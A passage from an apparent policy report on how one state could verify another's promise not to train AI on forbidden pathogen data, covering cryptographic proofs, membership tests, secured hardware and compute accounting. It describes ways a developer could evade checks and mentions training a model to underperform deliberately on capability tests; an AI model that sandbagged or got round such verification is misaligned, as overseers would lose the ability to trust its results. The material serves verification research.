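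Some questions about a dataset don't require proof of training. If the agreement required developers to use a particular safety dataset, A could use the Merkle tree to show that the committed corpus contains every file in that dataset. A zero-knowledge version of this proof would hide where the files are in the corpus.

Proving that a file is absent takes more preparation. The developer can sort the hashes of all its files before building the tree. Suppose the sorted list is 12, 27, 41, 58, and B asks about a forbidden file whose hash is 35. The developer shows that 27 and 41 are in the list and are next to each other. A file with hash 35 would have to be between them, so it isn't in the corpus. With a billion files, showing both neighbours takes about 60 further hashes. The developer also has to prove that it sorted the list correctly.

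B would learn the hashes of the two neighbouring files and could compare them with guesses about A's data. The developer could prevent this by committing to the sorted list and proving in zero knowledge that two neighbours with the right properties exist. But B would still have to give A the hash of every file it asked about, and A could test that hash against files it already knew.

Quotas limit how much data of each kind a developer may use. In the system by Akgül and colleagues, every example carries a tag for its source, licence and subject, and the proof counts how many examples with each tag go into training. One of their quotas allowed at most 600 medical examples in each pass through the data. If a pass used 250 medical examples in one part and 300 in another, the developer could prove that the total stayed within 600 without revealing the total or the examples. An auditor could ask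 for the total but still not see the files.

A's promise would amount to a quota of zero for anything tagged BDL-3 or BDL-4. The count of tagged files is reliable, but A's developer writes the tags. If the developer tagged a BDL-4 file as general text and trained on it, the proof would still correctly show that no file tagged BDL-4 was used.

### Comparing two secret lists

B would rather not tell A which files it is looking for. Private set intersection lets two parties compare secret lists and learn only which items appear on both.

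One method scrambles each file with two secret keys, one held by each side. The sides first turn every file into a number. To apply a key, a side raises the number to the power of its key, divides by an agreed prime and keeps the remainder. In this example, the prime is 23, side A's key is 3 and side B's key is 5. A has three files, numbered 2, 3 and 7. B's list has two forbidden files, numbered 3 and 5.

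| File | Number | After its owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first file | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A's second file | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A's third file | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| B's first forbidden file | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| B's second forbidden file | 5 | 20 | 19 |

Each side applies its key to its own numbers and sends the results to the other. B then applies its key to A's numbers, and A applies its key to B's and sends the results back. Applying the keys in either order gives the same result, so a file on both lists ends up as the same number, here 12. B learns that A has the first forbidden file. A has seen only 13 and 20 and can't work out B's list from them. Anyone could break this example by trying every key, but real systems use numbers too large for that.

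The method assumes that both sides enter the right lists. A's developer could leave the forbidden file out, so it would also have to prove that it had entered every file in the committed corpus. B could add documents that have nothing to do with pathogens. To prevent this, a body that both states trust could approve B's list and commit to it before the comparison. The two states could also limit the result to whether there was any match.

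The comparison also finds only exact copies, which is a more basic problem. Suppose B's list contains the sentence "The strain spreads faster in cold air," and A's corpus contains "Cold air speeds the strain's spread." The sentences mean the same thing but produce unrelated numbers. Comparing short passages instead of whole files would catch a copied paragraph in a longer document, but not one that a language model had reworded.

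Genetic data has the same weakness. The DNA triplets GAA and GAG code for the same amino acid, and someone could swap many such triplets in a gene without changing the protein it encodes. A and B could detect these swaps by converting every gene to its protein before comparing, but a change to a single amino acid would still prevent a match.

In principle, A could run an AI inspector over the hidden corpus and prove the results, which would let the check cover meaning as well as exact text. Gensyn's model trained on 400 billion tokens, or about 780 million passages of 512 tokens. At 41 seconds per passage, the fastest time that Liang and colleagues estimate for models with over a billion weights, one chip would need about 1,000 years. The actual figure could be quite different, because their system hides the model and reveals the text, while this check would have to hide the text. Checking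 a random sample would take much less computation but could easily miss a few forbidden files.

### Honest labels and undeclared models

Proofs of training establish what a developer did with a committed dataset, but not whether the dataset is authentic. Tan and colleagues assume that something else has already confirmed its authenticity, and they note that earlier work on proofs of training does the same. They exclude attacks in which the developer chooses or forges the dataset. That may be reasonable when a hospital supplies the records, but under a treaty, A's developer would assemble the corpus itself.

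In the one-weight example, the proof would still be valid if the developer had deliberately recorded the answer as 9 when it should have been 12. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about weather reports. A trusted system can confirm that a program got its report from a particular website, but not that the report was accurate.

An outside authority could sign each source of data, as in the system by Namazi and colleagues, so that A's developer couldn't invent records or change their labels. But A and B would have to agree on the authority, and no single body could vouch for a corpus drawn from millions of websites.

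Proofs of training practices have a similar limit. Like replay, a valid proof that Anthropic had run its faulty reward code would not have exposed the error.

These proofs also cover only the training that A declares. If A secretly trained a second model or fine-tuned a copy of the declared one, it would publish no commitment for that work, and B would have no proof to check.

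## Tests on the finished model

If A's developer refuses to publish commitments, take part in replays or produce proofs, B can study only the finished model, and only if the developer has released the weights or sold access to it. Copyright holders who suspect that a company trained a model on their work are often in the same position. If B has the weights, it can run its tests on its own computers without revealing to A which texts it is looking for.

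### How a membership test works

A membership test estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it uses, so a low loss is a sign of membership, but some texts have a low loss because they are easy to predict. A tester can account for this by comparing the model's loss with that of a reference model that did not train on the text. Suppose the tested model has a loss of 1.9 on a standard legal notice and 2.6 on a paper about bat viruses, and the reference model has losses of 1.9 and 2.8. The virus paper is more suspicious, despite its higher loss, because the tested model predicts it better than the reference model does. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes both the plain loss score and the difference from a reference model.

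B then chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. Researchers often report the true-positive rate at the threshold where the false-positive rate is 1%. They also report the AUC, which is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

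### How well the tests work

Early results made these tests look more accurate than they were. Many researchers had compared training texts from before a model's cutoff date with texts from after it that the model had not been trained on, so the two groups also differed in topic and style. In 2024 Das and colleagues showed that simple programs with no access to the model could separate such groups better than the published tests did. That same year, Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the same source and found that most tests did little better than guessing.

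In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues asked whether weak methods explained the poor results. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on random subsets of a web corpus. For each text, they compared the tested model's loss with the losses of reference models that had trained on the text and of others that had not. With 128 reference models, the AUC at six model sizes ranged from 0.547 (489 million weights) to 0.699 (85 million), and it did not rise or fall steadily with size.

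These scores are only slightly better than chance. Of the 1,000 texts ranked most likely to be training texts for a model with 140 million weights, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Detection improved when the team trained a model of that size on the same data ten times, with the AUC rising from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

B would struggle to copy this method. It would need data similar to A's secret corpus and enough computing power to train many models. It would also have to train some of them on BDL-4 files to find out whether A had done so.

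The most careful test so far needed only one new training run. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. Apart from these insertions, the institute's original model had trained on the same data in the same order, so it was a nearly perfect reference.

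The table shows how their results depended on the reference. It covers documents that the model had not trained on before and that the team inserted once. The last column gives the number of pairs needed to detect training on a whole collection.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of several scores) | 0.566 | Not reported |
| Public checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
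| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the best reference, the test caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adjusting for the random noise in each score raised this to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4%. But short posts from the website StackExchange were much easier to detect than scientific papers. The test caught 12.5% of full papers, which are closer to what B would be looking for.

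### How often a positive result would be wrong

Suppose B has 10,000 forbidden files and tests A's model on each, with a true-positive rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The number of positives depends on how many of the files A used.

| Forbidden files A used | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 20 | Fewer than 1 | 100 | 0.8% |
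| 500 | 19 | 95 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 50 | 79% |

B doesn't know which row applies. It would get about 100 flags even if A had kept its promise, and about 114 if A had used 500 of the files. Chance would typically move the count by about 10 in either direction, so B could easily mistake one case for the other. B certainly couldn't use a flag on a single file to accuse A.

### Testing a whole collection

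B's odds are much better when it asks whether A used a collection rather than a single document. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, inserting a document improved the model's score on it, relative to its partner, by an average of 0.0221 per token. The standard deviation across individual pairs was 0.0309, so one pair proves little. Averaging over n pairs divides the standard deviation by √n. With 13 pairs it falls to about 0.0086, and the average effect is more than two and a half times as large.

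At that size, the test would detect a used collection 80% of the time and wrongly flag an honest developer 5% of the time. A treaty would probably need a lower false positive rate. By the same approximation, lowering it to one in 1,000 would take about 31 pairs, or more than 200 if B had only the public checkpoint as its reference.

This assumes B has comparable files that A certainly did not use. Without them, the test's results can be badly wrong. Inserting the documents, which were mostly scientific papers, also made the model better at predicting papers that nobody had inserted, and this indirect gain was larger than the gain from inserting a particular paper. When the team compared 13 of the papers it had left out with StackExchange posts, the test falsely indicated more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers. A developer with a large, permitted collection of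 virology papers could look guilty for the same reason.

### Planting texts in advance

B can prepare its comparison files before anyone trains on the data. Suppose the custodian of a pathogen database writes 1,000 versions of a harmless sentence, picks one at random and adds it to the copy it releases. Because the choice is random, the released version has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss of all the versions on a model that has not trained on that copy, however unusual the model or its other training data.

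The false-positive rate is known in advance, but the test may still miss real use because one sentence in a large corpus has little effect on the model. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers once, twice, four times and eight times, they detected 6%, 14%, 41% and 79% of them at a false-positive rate of about 1%. These figures are rough because most repetition counts had only about 100 pairs. A custodian could make detection more likely by repeating its sentence or planting many different ones, but A's developer might remove repeated or odd-looking text. The custodian could also withhold one record from each pair of similar records, which would give B matched pairs without adding artificial text.

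Under the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, access to new pathogen data would be controlled, so marking each released copy would be a natural addition. Marking would not help with measurements from A's own laboratories, because no outside custodian handles them.

### Using the order of the training data

Choi and colleagues measured how a model's memory of its training text fades between checkpoints. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues found that this fading also leaves a trace of the training order in the finished model. They designed their test for a developer who suspects that someone has built on its model without permission. The developer measures how well the suspect model predicts a sample of the developer's own training texts, and checks whether it better predicts those that came later in training.

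If the developer shuffled its data at random and the suspect model has no connection with that training run, any correlation is due to chance. The developer can calculate the exact probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance, called the p-value. The team tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases the p-value was at most one in 100 million. The correlations were very small, between 0.001 and 0.1 in the main tests, so the method needs a great many texts. Three models largely escaped detection, but fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

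The test also appears to have exposed a false declaration. According to its documentation, one widely used Pythia model was trained on a version of the corpus without duplicates, but the results strongly suggest that it was trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

B could use this to check part of A's declaration. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who won't disclose everything could reveal the order of a harmless portion, such as Wikipedia articles. But A would have to commit to that order before training. Otherwise, it could sort the articles by how well the finished model predicts them and declare the result as the training order. Even an honest match would show only that A trained the model on these articles in this order, not which files it used in between.

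### Detecting another model's outputs

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale without permission. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim of over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). In October, The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* (The Indian Express).

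These remain allegations. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would prove them, and that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. Account records could show that someone collected a model's answers, but not what they did with them. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime who, after a separate accusation against Alibaba, called distillation a common industry technique and the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

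Some distillation is openly documented. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one of them, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and using them to train an Alibaba model. At talks in July, Chinese officials defended the technique as ordinary but said they were willing to act on proven theft, which makes the standard of proof important.

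*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for identifying which "teacher" model another model learned from. The test measures how much better a model predicts each candidate teacher's answers than an earlier version of the same model does. It identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 student models that the researchers had trained, and from ten candidates for seven public models already known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1.

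Deciding whether the teacher is on a list is harder than picking the best match from a list that includes it, and on this harder task the test identified 13 of the 19 students. When the team removed the true teacher from the list, the test gave no false positives if the team had calibrated it on that teacher's students, but gave five in 19 cases without that calibration. When the team could use only DeepSeek-R1's final answers and not its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. American companies usually hide the full reasoning of their commercial models, so the test may be least reliable in the cases that Washington and Beijing dispute.

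Rawat and colleagues also tried the test on models whose history is unknown. DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and o1 ranked near the top for DeepSeek-R1. For OpenAI's open-weight model, the best matches were DeepSeek-R1 and an earlier version of QwQ, but no suitable earlier version of the OpenAI model existed for comparison. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study, so the Chinese government would want its own experts to repeat it.

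A related test is designed to identify which examples were used for distillation. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that it reached an AUC of 0.855 on one dataset, where standard membership tests scored below 0.5. On pre-training data, the same test scored only 0.422. B would therefore need different tests for different stages of training.

If A had used a teacher model trained on BDL-4 files to write clean-looking data, these methods might identify the teacher, but only if B already suspected that model and could obtain its outputs.

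### When a test finds nothing

With suitable controls, a strong positive result can support a claim that A used certain data, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that it did not. The best single-document test described above missed most of the documents the team had inserted. B can also test only texts it has, so it could not test for any unpublished measurements of immune evasion from A's laboratories.

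*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that rewording also makes it less clear which texts count as training data. Even a change of format can reduce the measured effect. Banaei and colleagues found only about a third of the effect when they inserted papers as typesetting code and tested the model on text from the PDF versions.

Later training can also weaken the evidence. By the end of the experiment, documents inserted near its start had at most 21% of their peak effect. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning caused a smaller reduction, preserving 89% of the average remaining effect.

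If A's developer lets B use the model only through its own servers, the developer can read every text B submits. It could also answer from a cleaner model than the one it declared.

### Testing capabilities instead

B cares about forbidden data mainly because of what a model might learn from it, so B could test the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses instead of testing whether particular files were in the training data. Such a test would also detect knowledge that came from reworded files.

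But a high score wouldn't show that A had broken its promise, because the model could have learned from permitted papers or sequences. Nor would a low score show that A had kept it, since a few forbidden files might not change the result. Anthropic could measure the small effect of its filtering only because it had trained a second model without the filter, and B would have no second model for comparison. A's developer could also train the model to answer badly whenever a question looked like part of a test.

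The two states could instead agree on a separate limit on what models can do, such as the maximum benchmark score in Shavit's example. A capability test would then measure compliance directly, although B would still have to guard against deliberate underperformance. Under A's existing promise, a surprisingly good score would give B a reason to ask to inspect the training records. B could make a stronger case by testing the model on new, unpublished measurements, because A couldn't then dismiss a high score as memorised answers to a public test.

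## Inspecting data inside secured computers

Many of these checks would be easier if B's program could read A's files without revealing them to B. B could then replay training, count the documents on a subject or run an AI inspector over the corpus, and would need only the results. One design is the trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both states guard. Another is confidential computing, in which a chip isolates the program and signs a statement of what it ran.

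### A cluster that both sides guard

Shavit proposed the trusted cluster because zero-knowledge proofs were too slow for large training runs. An inspection would go as follows:

1. During training, A's developer saves its code, its data in order and regular checkpoints, and gives B hashes of them.
2. B uses the hashes to choose which training segments and which items of data to check.
3. B enters those hashes into the cluster, and A brings the files.
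4. The cluster hashes A's files and confirms that they match.
5. It runs the agreed programs, such as a replay of some segments or a test of the data.
6. It reports only "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.

The cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. A neutral third party could run it, or A and B could oversee it together.

Baker and colleagues divide the work of securing the cluster between the two sides. B supplies, guards and operates the chips because it fears a false result, while A controls everything that leaves because it fears a leak. People whom A trusts would manage an outer room, where they could block cables and radio signals, search B's operators on their way out and check what appears on the operators' screens. If B had hidden a spying function in the chips, it could not send any data out. A would presumably also keep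 or destroy the machines afterwards, in case a hidden memory chip held copied files. Someone could still bribe A's guards, but A already runs that risk in its own data centres.

Since replay may need the same type of chip that A used for training, Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type. But if A's own industry makes the chip, B has to worry about hidden functions that falsify results. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could convert its code to run on B's hardware. Another option is to simulate A's chips in software, but one of their interviewees estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the real chips. Reading the data is simpler, since B can run a text classifier on any chips it trusts.

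*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes an arrangement in which A and B don't have to trust any shared electronics. They would repeat computations, cross-check the results and share only simple analog parts that both can inspect.

### A chip that signs for what it ran

Confidential computing builds much of the protection into the chip, so an inspection could take place in an ordinary data centre. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on recent hardware. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never holds. When the program starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash, producing a statement called an attestation. B can trace the signature to the manufacturer and so confirm from another country that a genuine chip is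 running the agreed program.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to let two parties, A and B, combine their secrets. The protected program creates a new encryption key, and the chip includes that key in its attestation. A checks that the program is the one it approved, then encrypts its files so that only this program can read them. B can send a secret test in the same way. The chip then signs a statement that links the hashes of the program and the files to the result. In a data inspection, B would compare the hash of the files with the one A committed to before training.

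An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program works well. If a classifier misses reworded virology papers, B will receive a wrong answer with a genuine signature.

Large models run on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover those as well. Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt their links to the main processor and to each other. The older H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other H100s unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Allen and colleagues report that when a finished model is answering questions, the protection slows one with 8 billion weights by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

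### Whom each side has to trust

The table compares a trusted cluster with confidential computing in one of A's data centres.

| Question | Trusted cluster | Confidential computing on A's premises |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the chips? | B | A, usually from a commercial maker |
| Why would B believe the result? | B chose, guards and operates the chips | The maker vouches for the chip, and B believes that A has not tampered with it |
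| What keeps A's data secret? | A controls everything that leaves the site | A controls the building, and the program releases only the agreed result |
| What keeps B's test secret? | B guards and operates the machines | The chip's encryption |
| What could the maker's home state do? | Help A to cheat, if it can influence B's supplier | Press the maker to vouch for a false chip or to leave a weakness in a real one |

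Attackers with physical access have compromised hardware of this kind. A's government would have unlimited access to the chips in its own data centres, so B couldn't treat an attestation from there as proof by itself. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on current versions to protect state secrets against a determined effort by the United States or China. For those secrets, he suggests combining commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, much like Shavit's cluster.

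Attestation could still be useful alongside physical inspection. Shavit notes that most attacks on a chip damage it in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. B could therefore accept attestations from all of A's chips and send inspectors to examine a random sample of the chips.

The maker's nationality would also matter. Nvidia, Intel and Amazon, which made the hardware for several of the systems described below, are American. If the United States used such chips to check China, Chinese officials would worry that the makers had left weaknesses in them, and American officials would worry that Chinese engineers had tampered with them. If China used its own chips, the United States would have little reason to believe the chips' attestations.

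Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and comparing them with a disclosed design. This could be slow and expensive, and chipmakers would have to reveal valuable secrets. If inspectors found a flaw in the hardware, chipmakers usually couldn't repair chips they had already sold. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on hardware from several makers. A could run it once on an American chip and once on a Chinese one, and each government could rely on the result from the chip it trusted. But this would put A's data at greater risk, because a weakness in either chip could expose it.

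### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose A and B agree that no more than 5% of the text used to train a large language model may be about virology. Unlike A's promise about BDL-3 and BDL-4 files, this rule allows a few passages on the subject.

In March, before training, A's developer divides its corpus into a billion passages of 500 tokens each. It builds a Merkle tree from them and sends B the final hash.

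The two states then choose a classifier, a model that labels each passage as virology or something else. They test it on passages that both may read. It correctly labels 95% of the virology passages and wrongly labels 1% of the others as virology. These rates might not hold for A's corpus, since classifiers can do worse on real documents than on test material.

In September, the developer brings the corpus to the trusted cluster. A and B each enter a secret random number, and the cluster combines the numbers to draw 10,000 passages, so neither side can control the selection. The cluster uses the Merkle tree to confirm that each passage belongs to the corpus from March, and then runs the classifier.

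If exactly 5% of the corpus is virology, the classifier should flag about 570 passages: 475 of the 500 that are about virology and 95 of the other 9,500. Chance would typically move the total by about 23 in either direction. A and B have therefore agreed that the corpus fails if the classifier flags more than 640. A corpus at the 5% limit would fail less than once in 500 inspections. A corpus with 6% virology would fail about five times in six, and one with 7% almost every time.

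The classifier flags 512 passages. The cluster displays "passed" on a screen both sides can see, and A's guards make sure nothing else leaves the room. B now has good evidence that the committed corpus obeys the rule. The cluster could replay parts of the training during the same visit to connect that corpus with A's model.

A rule with no allowance would be harder to verify with a yes-or-no answer. The classifier would have to check every passage, and someone would have to review its millions of false alarms without telling B what they contained. Baker and colleagues consider human auditors, who could adapt their tests as they went but would remember what they saw. AI auditors could also adapt their tests, and the operators could wipe their memory afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI auditors would be capable and reliable enough.

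### What repeated questions could reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a hundred answers carry at most a hundred bits, about as much as 12 typed letters. B couldn't steal a model with a trillion weights this way, but it could learn trade secrets by choosing its questions well.

B might ask whether more than 50% of the corpus is computer code, then, if not, whether more than 25% is, and keep halving the range. Seven accurate answers would give the share to within one percentage point. By repeating this for other subjects, B could work out the developer's data mixture.

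Overlapping questions could reveal information about individual passages. Suppose B is allowed to choose which passages the classifier reads. B asks whether the classifier flags more than 40 of the first 1,000 passages, then asks the same about the first 999. If the first answer is yes and the second is no, B knows that the classifier flagged passage 1,000.

If B keeps its program secret, a program described as measuring virology content could instead return "failed" whenever the corpus contains a particular book. The timing of the answer could also carry information. If the program could finish at any of 1,000 moments, the timing would convey up to ten more bits.

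A and B could limit these leaks by fixing the questions and the number of inspections in advance, drawing samples jointly, and releasing every answer at a set time. Baker and colleagues add that a Prover who knows the test may be able to work out what information to expect. For example, A could run the agreed classifier on the same sample and would notice if the cluster gave a different answer.

B has similar reasons to limit inspections. If A could submit one practice corpus after another, it could learn which rewordings escape B's classifier.

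### Systems tested on finished models

Schnabl and colleagues built a working version of their audit on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts for each. In their design, the protected program publishes only an overall score with an attestation. Users can later confirm that they are talking to the same model that was scored.

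The prototype ran on ordinary processors without a graphics chip, and the team had to compress the model because memory was limited. It handled 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics chip. It scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics chip, but their own prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches their test on processors without the protection. They expect a version using graphics chips with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

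These tests involved running a finished model (inference), not training one. They are still relevant to data inspections, because a classifier used to inspect a corpus is also a finished model. A model of this size would take about a month to process the 10,000 passages in the example at the prototype's speed, compared with about seven hours at the graphics chip's speed.

Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation while keeping the data secret from one another. He believes this approach could already work at scale for commercial AI. But the participants were cooperating, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the protection would withstand a hostile government.

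### Systems tested on training

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a system for recording how a model was trained. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, developed it with the startup Mithril Security. AICert uses a trusted platform module, a security component found in most servers. The module records hashes of the server's software as the server starts, so any change to the software changes the record. AICert then links the training code and data to the final weights in a signed certificate.

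Aguirre and Millet demonstrated the certificate only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud, though they call it "irrefutable proof" of a model's origin. No third party had audited the system, and its developers had not yet tested how well it resisted attack. The demonstration supports the idea of linking declared data to a model, but it doesn't show that A could keep a corpus secret in the process.

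*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can attest to pre-training, fine-tuning and statistics about a dataset while keeping the dataset secret. In principle, A could use it to prove to B what share of its corpus a classifier had labelled as virology without showing the text.

Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on a disk that A controls. A could let the program hash a clean file and then replace the file before training used it. To prevent this, the system hashes each record as the program reads it. Training often reads records in random order, so the system combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on order, just as 12 + 27 + 41 is 80 in any order.

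Chantasantitam and colleagues tested their system on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, and it added less than 11% overhead to common operations. They also used proof-checking software to confirm that the protocol is secure under their assumptions. However, those assumptions include that the Intel and Nvidia hardware is trustworthy, and they exclude physical attacks, which would be among B's main worries.

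Developers could also protect only part of the training computation. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design in which a protected processor holds the model and its random numbers and sends the heaviest calculations to an ordinary graphics chip. The processor then repeats a random selection of those calculations to check the results. The design is meant for training that limits what a model reveals about individual examples. As with replay, random checks would be poor at catching a small number of false steps.

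Two companies are testing hardware that could help check training and inference in data centres. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices on the network record traffic, and other computers repeat some of the work to check whether the results match. The pilot uses DiFR, a method for checking the outputs of finished models, so success would not by itself show that the system could verify training.

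According to the same post, the startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods there. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. The post reports no results from either project. A and B would learn most from tests in which the attackers could open the machines, because each government could open those in its own data centres.

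## Undeclared training and the testimony of staff

The checks described so far start from A's declaration, so even if A passed them all, B would learn nothing about an undeclared run in another building. To detect such a run, B needs evidence that doesn't depend on the declaration. It can look at the chips, which can do only a limited amount of computation per hour, and at the people who run them.

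### Accounting for the chips

Compute accounting asks whether A's declared work explains how much it used its chips. For a training run, the calculation is

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training achieves. Suppose A declares a run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Each chip then does about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run accounts for about 69 million chip-hours. But B has counted 37,000 chips, and power meters show they were busy for 90 days, a total of 80 million chip-hours. In the unexplained 13%, the chips could have done about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 15 times the level that MIRI's draft agreement prohibits.

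A could try to close the gap by declaring work it did not do. To catch this, the version that Baker and colleagues outline has physically secured chips repeat samples of the declared work, while sensors in the data centre provide the total.

The gap may also have an innocent explanation. At 35% utilisation, the same run would use 79 million chip-hours, leaving almost none unaccounted for. Utilisation falls when chips wait for data or for each other and when hardware fails, and the losses vary with the model, the cluster and the quality of the software. But a dishonest developer could achieve 40%, declare 35% and use the spare chip-hours for a secret run.

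B could time a replayed segment to test the declared figure, but a small cluster wouldn't reproduce the delays among tens of thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem to estimate the best utilisation a given cluster could reach on a given workload and the power it would draw. A would also have to account for everything else its chips did, including failed runs, experiments and serving customers, each with its own utilisation.

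Compute accounting can therefore expose a large secret run in a data centre that B monitors, but it has almost no chance of exposing a small one. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models about dangerous biology, the fine-tuning took 17 hours on two chips. Those 34 chip-hours are less than a two-millionth of the 80 million in the example.

A bigger model wouldn't make much difference. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on the same 305 million tokens would take about 1,300 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, using the standard estimate of six operations per weight for each token. To notice this, B would have to account for A's chip use to within one part in 60,000. A could also do the training in about 13 hours with a hundred chips at a site B didn't know about.

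Finding such buildings is a separate task, for which Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using infrared images of a data centre's heat, electricity use, customs records and large payments for chips. They also list ways around each method. A state could put the data centre underground or inside a power plant, release its heat into a large body of water, buy through shell companies or use older chips. They warn that even energy readings may reveal only large violations, so these methods suit a search for thousands of chips.

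### What insiders could reveal

The engineers on a secret project know about it no matter how little computing power it uses. In principle, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence could therefore each give B all the information it needs, but Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of all three is unclear.

Whistleblower programmes have been described as relatively simple and ready to use. Staff would report suspected violations confidentially to the Verifier, within a narrow scope that protects other secrets. Success would depend on how many people took part in the violation and how loyal they were. If each person had an independent 2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 98% for a project of 200 people but only about 10% for a team of five, which may be enough to fine-tune an existing model. These estimates are also too high, because a threat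 that silences one engineer will probably silence the others.

There is good evidence from other fields that rewards can lead people to disclose information. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

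In that case the US government wanted to know about the fraud. In the pathogen case, A's government might have ordered the violation, and it could treat a report to B as espionage. Wasil and colleagues expect that a determined state might physically or digitally stop its staff from contacting the Verifier. They suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy. If inspectors routinely talk to many employees, an engineer doesn't have to seek them out and draws less attention by meeting them.

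Baker and colleagues think interviews may reveal a violation when people's accounts don't match. They say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Without it, the method depends on whether the people involved can lie convincingly, and A's government could rehearse them, insist on having an official in the room or threaten their families. Inspectors also have to find the right people. If five employees out of 5,000 know about a secret run, interviewing 100 at random has about a 10% chance of reaching at least one of them.

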